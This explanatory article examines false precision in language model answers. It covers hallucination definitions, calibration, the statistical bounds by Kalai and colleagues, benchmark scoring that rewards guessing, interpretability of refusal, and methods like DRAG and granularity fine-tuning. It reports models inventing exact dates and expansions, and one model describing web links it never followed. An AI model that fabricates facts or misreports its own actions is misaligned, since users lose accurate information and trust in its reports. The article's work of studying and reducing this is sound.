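# False precision in language model answers: when exactness and confidence signal hallucination

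## What false precision means in a model's answer

False precision is detail that goes beyond what the speaker's knowledge or evidence supports. In science and engineering, it usually means giving a figure more digits than the measurement justifies, such as stating a field's area to the square centimetre after only pacing it out. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, often produce a related kind when they give an exact date, sum, name or reference on a subject about which they have little or no information. They usually word it as confidently as they would a well-known fact.

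Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the public library in Ostrey Mills, an invented small town, and the chatbot answers that the library opened on 12 May 1927 with 3,412 books and cost $18,650 to build. If the model's training text mentioned the library only once, in a line of a county history that put its founding in the 1920s, that text would support the decade but not the exact date, the number of books or the cost.

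Those details are hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them more briefly as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and describes a real case similar to the library example. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also gave three wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation.

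Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for a strict rule under which an answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1927" is an expression of uncertainty, not a hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, take much the same position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, also require that the statement lack qualifying language, but they include statements that an expert judges to be unverified as well as false ones. This wider definition matters for the library example. If the doors did open on 12 May 1927, the model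 got the date right by luck, and a definition that covers only false statements would not count its answer as a hallucination.

"Knowledge" is also a loose word when applied to a model. Kim and colleagues use it to mean relevant information stored in the model. In practice, they count a fact as accessible if the model answers correctly when the question is reworded in some way without added hints.

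The last term needed to describe the library answer is granularity, which is how fine or coarse an answer is, such as whether it gives a day, a year or a century. *Granuscore* (2026) proposes an automatic measure of granularity, which it describes as how coarsely or finely a text expresses its information. Answers at several levels can be correct at once. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) notes that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born.

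A more precise answer claims more, and *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives a formula for how much. For dates, it uses a logarithmic scale that runs from no information, for an answer accurate only to the nearest thousand years, to full information, for an exact day. A decade works out at about 36% of the information in an exact day, and a year at about 54%. So if a model has grounds only for "the 1920s" but answers "12 May 1927", its answer claims nearly three times as much information as it can support.

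Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, call false precision "overcommitment", meaning a claim more specific than the evidence supports. In their example, the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva, and the draft answer adds a year that the evidence doesn't contain. The useful repair is to drop the year and keep Geneva. False precision and hallucination overlap heavily but are not the same. An invented claim such as "Ostrey Mills has never had a library" would be a hallucination with no fine detail in it.

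### Precision and accuracy

False precision is precision without support. A model that gives the speed of light in a vacuum as 299,792,458 metres per second is precise and correct. *SI unit*, the page on the metre from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives that figure as exact because the metre is defined by it. A model that says sunlight takes several hours to reach the Earth is vague and wrong, since the trip takes a little over eight minutes. A reader who distrusted every exact figure and trusted every rough one would misjudge both answers.

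In its international vocabulary of measurement science, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement among repeated measurements of the same thing, and *measurement accuracy* as closeness to the true value. JCGM warns against using one word for the other. In everyday speech, "precise" can also mean detailed.

The three dates the chatbot gave for Kalai's birthday were each precise in the everyday sense, because they specified a day. As a set they were imprecise in the metrologist's sense, because they disagreed, and they were also inaccurate. If the chatbot had given the same wrong date three times, its answers would have been precise in both senses but still inaccurate. Ellinger and Groh note that models can confidently and consistently reproduce false associations from their training, so agreement among repeated answers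 is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the world.

### Three kinds of confidence

People who say that a chatbot "sounded confident" may have any of three things in mind.

Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or by asking the same question many times and checking how far the answers agree. Ellinger and Groh illustrate the second method with Albert Einstein's date of birth, where the sampled answers differ on the day and month but all fall in 1879. Internal confidence can therefore be high for one part of an answer and low for another. In their experiments, they sampled 20 answers per question and took the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared.

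Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports when asked, as a percentage or in words. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question and then rate its answer from 0 (no belief) to 10 (full confidence).

Tone is how sure the wording sounds, whether or not anyone asked about certainty. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) call it linguistic assertiveness in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. The scoring instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) rate wording from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (no room for doubt), and they rank "almost certain" above "very good chance". Ordinary users judge a model's certainty mainly by its tone because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, users can't see the internal scores.

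All three signals can disagree within one answer. In the library example, with invented numbers, the sentence "The library opened on 12 May 1927" sounds completely certain. Asked how sure it is, the model might report 70%. Asked the original question afresh ten times, it might give 12 May twice and eight other dates. Stated and internal confidence are not interchangeable. Across 30 openly available models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two on individual questions, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together and 0 that they have no linear relation. That figure comes from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and the study treats internal probabilities as only a proxy for uncertainty.

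Hedging words can also leave it unclear which part of an answer is in doubt. Einstein was born on March 14, 1879. If a model gives his birth date as "Probably March 10, 1879", an example from Ellinger and Groh, the reader cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. A model that is sure only of the year would do better to answer "In 1879", without a hedge.

Judging whether any kind of confidence deserves belief requires comparing it with results. A good match between the two is called calibration. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gives 80% confidence on 100 of them and 50% on the other 100. It is well calibrated if about 80 answers in the first group and about 50 in the second are right. If only 55 in the first group are right, the model is overconfident in that group by 25 percentage points.

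Calibration compares confidence with accuracy across a whole set of answers, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

### Where the words come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given everything in the conversation so far. The software around it picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this prediction of upcoming words as the essence of such models. After "The library opened on", nearly all the probability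 goes to tokens that begin a date, because similar sentences in the training text continue with one. If the model has learned the right date, the probability gathers on it. If it has not, the probability may spread thinly over many dates, but the software still picks one, and the two results look alike on the page. The model could also abstain, or decline to answer, for example with "I don't know", but OpenAI argues that common training and testing methods reward guessing instead.

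That description fits a model answering from memory, meaning from what training stored in its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Many chatbots can also search the web, and users can paste in documents. Text from either source becomes part of the conversation, and the model uses it to predict its next words. If the user had attached the library's first annual report, the model could have copied a count of 3,412 books from it.

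The largest difference for a reader is provenance, the source or measurement behind a figure or reference. An answer built on a document can point to a page the reader can open. A figure from the model's memory normally comes with no record of its source, and it may not have one. A model can also describe a search it never made. Norman and colleagues recount a case in which users wanted early-voting dates and asked the model to describe the links it had followed from an official government site. The model described a path through web pages that did not exist.

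Retrieval makes answers more reliable by adding outside information, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains, but it does not change the model's capacity to assess its own knowledge. A model can also misreport a source it has been given. In an example from the survey by Huang and colleagues, the retrieved passage places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary moves it to the region's mountain ranges. The survey calls this a faithfulness error, which is a departure from the user's instructions or the supplied text. It distinguishes this from a factuality error, which conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them.

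It can be unclear whether an answer should be judged against the real world or against the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The answer "He is fictional and has no real address" is true of the world but conflicts with the passage.

### Cues

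A reader who can't see the model's probabilities has to rely on cues, which are visible features of the answer, or of the answer and question together, that help the reader judge whether the answer is false. Three cues are relevant to false precision, and the library answer could show any of them.

- The detail is finer than the model's knowledge is likely to be. An exact opening day for an obscure building is a case of this.
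- The answer is confident and specific, but the question is unanswerable. An unanswerable question has no correct specific answer, because its subject does not exist, its premise is false, or nobody knows. If Ostrey Mills never had a library, any opening date is wrong.
- No source could support the figure or reference. If the town kept no accounts of the building work and nobody else recorded the cost, then $18,650 has no possible provenance.

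A cue changes the probability that an answer is false but doesn't prove it false. The size of the change depends on the base rate, the share of all answers of that kind that are false. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers about small-town history are false, and that the cue appears in 15 of those 20 and in 20 of the 80 true ones. Then 35 answers carry the cue, and 15 of them, about 43%, are false. That is more than double the base rate, but most answers with the cue are still true. Of the 65 answers without the cue, 5 are false, or about 8%. If the subject is easier, so that only 2 answers in 100 are false, and the cue appears in the same proportions of false and true answers, an answer with the cue is false only about 6% of the time.

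## How a model comes to state an exact answer it does not know

False answers are common for some kinds of fact and rare for others. A model that never misspells a common word may still invent a person's birthday. Much of the difference comes from what a model can learn from text, and some comes from how developers score models afterwards.

### From a question to a date

In May 2025, OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

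As with the library's opening date, the wording of the request makes the model more likely to give a date. The model could also refuse, but even with the words "if you know" in the request, a refusal is likely only if training has taught the model to refuse when it lacks the information.

The software then chooses the digits. Suppose the model has no record of Kalai's birthday and gives 15 June a probability of 0.6%, 3 July 0.5%, and hundreds of other dates similar probabilities (these numbers are invented). The software draws the day first. If it draws "15", that becomes part of the text, and the model computes probabilities for the month given that the day is 15. The software then draws "06", and the answer is complete.

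The user sees only "15-06", not its 0.6% probability. Asking again triggers a new random draw, which is how one model can give three different birthdays for the same man. Some software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing at random. The model then tends to repeat the same date, even if that date was only slightly more likely than hundreds of others.

Longer answers work the same way but contain more details that can be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). Each gave a different expansion, and all three were wrong. Claude also described a closed-end fund and named the exchange where it trades. None asked where the user had seen the abbreviation, which a careful human assistant probably would have done.

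### Facts that appear once

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and, ideally, admits ignorance. The main mathematical result about invented facts concerns the base model.

Predicting text well is a different goal from stating the truth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes whole sentences of that kind from scratch, almost all will be false, however natural they sound.

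People who write "She was born on" usually know the date and give it next. A model that predicts such text well will therefore also give a date, whether or not it has seen that woman's birthday.

An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to predict how often a model will be wrong. Imagine a training set with 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, in which 40 celebrities appear 20 times each and 200 other people appear once. The share of statements about people who appear once, here 20%, estimates the chance that the next statement drawn from the same source will be about someone who is not in the training set. The model has no information about that person, so any date it names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A base model that gives a date as often as its training text does will therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

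The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, 200 of the 240 people, or 83%, appear only once. The errors need not involve those 200 people, because a model might remember all their birthdays. The one-off statements matter because they indicate how many other people the training set missed.

Kalai and colleagues state the result as a lower bound on the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

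Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer (the "singleton rate"), m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99% for any learning method, so changing the architecture or improving the model's memory does not remove it.

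With s at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million training examples, the bound is about 18%. With one million examples, it falls to about 8% because the correction term containing N is larger. The bound is therefore close to 20% only for very large training sets. No proof could raise the bound much above the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient method can keep a calibrated model's error rate at or just above that rate.

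The argument depends most on the assumption that the model is calibrated, in a narrower sense than its confidence matching its accuracy across a set of answers. Calibration here concerns the answers to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives those answers and their total probability in the source of the training text. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. If the model gave those answers too much weight overall, scaling them down would improve its predictions, and training rewards better predictions.

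The other assumptions simplify the setting. The training data contain no errors, and test questions come from the same source as training questions. Each question has one right answer, which is picked at random from a set of equally likely ones and can be written only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when the training data contain falsehoods or when a fact can take several forms. The assumption of pure randomness, however, overstates hallucination, since many real facts are partly guessable. For example, a surname gives some evidence of a person's nationality, though almost none of their day of birth.

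Kalai and Vempala's original bound covered a model that generates documents unprompted, with at most one arbitrary fact in each. It didn't include questions or the option to say "I don't know", and it required unseen facts to be about equally likely to be true. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about who ate what, and where, appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the facts of this kind that it generates. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between facts that appear once, calibration and hallucination.

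### Why models learn spelling and not birthdays

The same base model that generates false birthdays almost never misspells a word, even though birthdays and spelling both require getting small details exactly right.

OpenAI offers an analogy with photographs of pets. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the two apart, because cats look like other cats. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no program could learn to predict them, because a pet's appearance doesn't reveal the day it was born. Spelling is like the first task, since every page of text provides more evidence of the same few thousand patterns. Learning a million birthdays doesn't help a program predict another one.

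A more general theorem in Kalai and colleagues' paper makes this comparison exact. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a set probability, and as an error otherwise. The theorem then gives

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − v/e − δ

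where v is the number of valid statements and e the number of erroneous ones. The v/e term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For spelling, sorting is easy, so the right-hand side is near zero and the theorem forces no errors. For the birthdays of people absent from the training data, sorting is no better than tossing a coin. The sorting error is near 50%, and the writing error must then be near 100%.

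A model can also give a wrong exact answer when the question contains all the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". OpenAI attributes this to a poor fit between the model and the task, since the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled out the word and got the correct count of 1.

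The theory also doesn't explain why models invent references. Real books and articles tend to appear many times in the training data, on CVs and in indexes and bibliographies, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, because a model has to store many kinds of information besides titles.

### Avoidable in principle

Kalai and Vempala warn that the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, does not apply to every chatbot. Their bound applies to models that satisfy the calibration condition, and post-training can trade some of that calibration for fewer hallucinations.

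OpenAI illustrates this with a question-and-answer database connected to a calculator. The system answers anything it can look up or compute and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. But it predicts ordinary text very poorly, because people writing about a birthday rarely stop mid-sentence to say they don't know the date. Its δ is therefore large, and the bound allows its error rate to be zero.

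Recognising ignorance can also be easier than acquiring knowledge. OpenAI points out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori. A model that has learned some Māori has the harder task of judging which questions it can answer.

DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training when it produced three birthdays for Kalai, so the bound on base models can't fully explain those answers. Post-training could have taught the model to abstain, but in this case it didn't.

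### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, that developers use to compare them. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003 points, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Over 10,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always guessed would score about 27 points and give about 9,973 people the wrong birthday, while a model that admitted it didn't know would score 0.

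The rule favours exactness as well as guessing. In OpenAI's example, a student bluffing about a date in an exam writes "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be closer to what the student knows. If the marking scheme accepts only the exact date, the vaguer and more honest answer scores zero. A developer could train a model to give vaguer answers when it is unsure, but those answers would earn no credit on a benchmark that counts only exact matches.

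Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has another model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, a made-up answer may score higher than "I don't know".

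Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% incorrectly and declined to answer 63.2%.

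They then told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure. It almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%, which is about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The model could always have given these wrong answers, and the scoring instruction largely determined whether it did.

Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI notes that when a search finds nothing useful, a model graded on accuracy still does better by guessing.

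### What a wrong answer should cost

If the problem is that errors carry no penalty, one remedy is to add one. If each wrong answer loses one point, the blind birthday guess has an expected score of 1/365 − 364/365, or about −0.99, which is far worse than the 0 for abstaining.

How large should the penalty be? Suppose a model has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering has an expected score of

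p − (1 − p)L

and abstention scores 0. Answering is worthwhile when p is greater than (1 − p)L. To make the model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, set the two sides equal at p = t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its formula.) A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, and abstain when the penalty is 3, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

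A very small penalty for wrong answers is enough to stop pure guessing. With a penalty of 1/364 of a point, guessing a birthday at random scores the same on average as abstaining. Partly informed guesses, such as an exact date when the model can identify only the month, require larger penalties.

Giving partial credit for abstention has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

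Some school and university entrance exams have used negative marking for years. Kalai and colleagues propose combining it with what they call open rubrics, with the grading rules for errors and abstentions stated in each question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers want developers to apply this to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

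They tried the idea on four models in February 2026, again with SimpleQA. They built a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. This would catch the birthday error, since two random dates seldom match. They then scored each model with and without the safeguard, both when the question mentioned scoring and when it didn't.

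| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | One point off per error, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | One point off per error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

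*Average score per question, without the safeguard → with it.*

When the question didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. It raised every score when each error lost one point. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard helped under both schemes. The small gains in the fourth column, however, came from a different procedure. The instructions there ruled out abstention, so Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard to have the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer.

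The four models remained overconfident even when the question included the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the safeguard. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a useful safeguard, but not how often developers have acted on that reason. The larger claim, that leaderboards keep models hallucinating, depends on the plausible assumption that companies build models to score well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical weakness, because ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstained also don't cover an answer such as "probably the 1920s".

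### Familiar names

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so something inside them must determine when they answer and when they decline. Researchers have found part of this mechanism, and it appears to respond to whether the model recognises a name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and quizzed Google's Gemma 2 models about them. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, to look for components that were active for one group and not the other.

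Some components worked across all four types of subject. One responded to real names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to altered ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best components were in the model's middle layers and responded after the model had read the name but before it had produced any of the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these components. They asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the model refused to answer nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the model's ability to produce that component, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" component lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could still change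 individual answers. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer once the "known" component was strengthened.

Part of the explanation is that the "unknown" component interferes with recall. Later parts of the model normally attend to the name and copy facts associated with it to the place where the answer will appear. When the component is active, they attend less to the name.

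These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and their effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They establish that the components can control refusal, but not how often the components misfire in ordinary use.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model's default response to a factual question is to refuse, but components that detect a familiar name turn this default off. They suggest that hallucinations often occur when this happens by mistake. It could easily happen when a question asks for an unfamiliar fact about a familiar name. Kalai has written widely read papers, so a model could easily recognise his name without knowing his birthday. That would fit the result of the birthday test, although neither study examined DeepSeek-V3.

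The mechanism also suggests that questions are risky when they ask for an obscure detail about something with a familiar name. A model might decline to say when the library in the invented town of Ostrey Mills opened, because the town's name was not in its training data. If the question is about a minor branch library in Boston, the city's name could be enough to turn off the refusal, even though the model has not learned that opening date either.

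### Questions that make inventing easy

Recognition can't be the only factor, because models often invent answers about names they have never seen. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that how often models do this depends heavily on the kind of fact requested.

The SyntHal test consists of questions about invented subjects, so the right response is always to decline. It has 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as the link between a company and its chief executive or between a landmark and its country. In a trial of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, models placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States and the non-existent star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. Another model-generated answer named Golan Vekstein as head of Dalete Systems, which doesn't exist either.

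The rate of invented answers varied between relations, and Lu and colleagues could predict much of the variation from a property called linearity. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. In a highly linear relation, one fixed set of multiplications and additions turns the list for almost any subject into something close to the list for the right answer. For example, the same calculation leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and from the Colosseum to Italy. For other relations, such as the one between a person and their father, a single calculation works less well, and the model presumably has to rely more on what it has stored about each person.

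To measure this, Lu and colleagues fitted a recipe to three quarters of the real examples of each relation and tried it on the rest. The score is the improvement in how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The relation between landmark and country scored 0.94, and the relation between company and chief executive scored 0.62.

Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers ranged from .58 to .84 in the four models. Linearity therefore accounts for between about a third and 70% of the variation in that rate in a straight-line fit. In two larger models, the correlation was .90 (24 billion parameters) and .58 (123 billion parameters).

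Lu and colleagues propose that the recipe itself leads models to make up answers. Given an invented landmark, it still produces something that resembles a country, which the model can then give as its answer. Where no recipe works well, the model has no such answer ready and is more likely to decline. Their results for real subjects fit this idea. When models gave a wrong answer about a highly linear relation, it was more often of the right type, such as naming Nike as the maker of the "iISO flash shoe", which is a camera fitting. For less linear relations, models more often made up people who don't exist. The models were also more accurate on highly linear relations when they did answer, so the structure that helps a model with real landmarks may also mislead it on fictional ones.

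That causal account is untested. Relations also differ in how many plausible answers they have. There are around 200 countries but millions of possible chief executives, and guessing from a short list may be easier. Lu and colleagues checked for this and found that linearity still added predictive power, but they say their checks don't fully separate the two explanations. The prompt asked for "a single short phrase", which may also have raised the overall rate of invention. To settle whether the causal account is right, researchers would need an experiment like Ferrando and colleagues', in which they alter the supposed mechanism inside the model and see whether the invented answers stop.

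## Detail finer than the model's knowledge

A model's answer can combine the correct year of an event with a fabricated day. In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates were wrong, but the year alone would have been a correct answer.

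A test that accepts only exact matches would have marked "1958" wrong as well. Yona's team therefore built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail, 2.9 per question on average. It accepts "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England" as Fiona Lewis's birthplace. A language model wrote the coarser answers from short descriptions in Wikidata. When the researchers checked 124 questions by hand, they found no factual errors, though a few answers were too obvious to be informative, such as "a music label" for the label that represents a singer.

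GRANOLA-EQ counts an answer as accurate if it matches an accepted answer at any level of detail. A separate informativeness score gives 1 point for the finest correct answer and less for each coarser one.

The team also devised Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which produces coarser answers. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ. A language model then reads the answers and states what they have in common, or replies "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For the three Bils dates, the result should be "1958".

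With ordinary answering, Google's PaLM 2-M got 50% of the questions wrong and gave correct but coarse answers to about 5%. With DRAG, it got between 35% and 37% wrong, gave correct but coarse answers to about 20%, and declined to answer 7%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then declined about 20% of the questions, many of which it could have answered less exactly.

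The difference matters most for obscure subjects. With DRAG, the accuracy of exact answers fell steeply as the subject's Wikipedia page views fell, but accuracy levelled off when coarser answers also counted. Yona's team concluded that models hold information about rare subjects, but that it is less precise. An exact date for a little-known person therefore deserves more suspicion than one for a famous person, even though the model may well have the decade right.

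### Teaching a model to stop at the year

DRAG needs several answers to produce one. Ellinger and Groh tested whether a model could learn to choose the right level in a single answer. They fine-tuned, or further trained, four openly available models on a small set of examples: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion).

Their main data set, Vital Persons, covers 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of its most important biographies. The questions ask when and where each person was born and died, and the reference answers come from Wikidata. The researchers set aside 10% of the people for testing.

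They built the training examples from each model's own answers, teaching it to give the most precise value shared by at least 16 of its 20 sampled answers. If fewer than 16 agreed even on the century, it learned to say "I don't know". The shared value did not have to be true. GRANOLA-EQ questions made up 5% of the training by weight, and their target was the most precise correct answer that the model consistently rated above 20 wrong alternatives.

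The resulting examples show how much the precision of a model's knowledge varies. LFM2.5's answers agreed on an exact day for only 89 of the training questions, and on nothing finer than a century for 728. For Gemma 4, the counts were 1,318 and 53. All of these questions were about well-known people, and both models can write a full date equally fluently, so knowing which model produced a date gives a reader some evidence about whether to trust the day.

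Before any fine-tuning, many of the dates marked wrong had the right year. When Ellinger and Groh shortened every date finer than a year in Ministral's test answers to just the year, accuracy rose from 38.36% to 74.53%. This means that about 59% of the answers marked wrong had contained the right year. The same calculation gives 59% for Qwen and 67% for Gemma. Some of these answers may have been fully correct, because the researchers count a complete date as wrong if Wikidata records only the year.

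Accuracy alone would favour cutting every date back to the century. To balance it against informativeness, Ellinger and Groh use a utility score. A wrong answer scores −1, however vague, and no answer scores 0. A correct date scores

G = ln(1000 / w) / ln(1000 / d)

where w is the width of the answer in years and d is the width of a single day, 1/365 of a year. On this scale, which starts from a range of 1,000 years, a correct day scores 1 and a correct year about 0.54.

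Suppose a model is 40% sure of the day of an event and 95% sure of the year. Its expected scores are

- for the day: 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 1 = −0.20
- for the year: 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.46

The model should give the year. Naming the day would be worse than not answering at all.

Answering is better than staying silent when the model's chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + G). That threshold is 50% for a day, 65% for a year, 74% for a decade and 85% for a century. It rises because a vaguer answer scores less when it is right. In the example, though, giving the day is better than giving the year only if the model is more than about 73% sure of the day.

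The table gives the results for dates. In the middle column, the researchers cut all of a model's dates back to the single level of detail that gave the highest utility on the test questions. That level was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the other three models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cut to one fixed level | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | 13.8% (−0.74) | 87.1% (0.03) | 56.0% (0.03) |
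| Ministral 3 | 38.4% (−0.24) | 74.5% (0.15) | 69.5% (0.30) |
| Qwen3.5 | 61.0% (0.20) | 84.0% (0.29) | 70.1% (0.38) |
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% (−0.03) | 83.3% (0.30) | 62.6% (0.16) |

*Accuracy on questions about dates, with average utility in brackets.*

Fine-tuning raised accuracy and utility on dates for all four models. For Ministral and Qwen, it also gave higher utility than the fixed cut, even though the researchers chose the level of the cut after seeing the test results. A fixed cut drops the day even when the model knows it. Fine-tuned Ministral still gave Judy Garland's full birth date, 10 June 1922, which 19 of its 20 sampled answers had agreed on.

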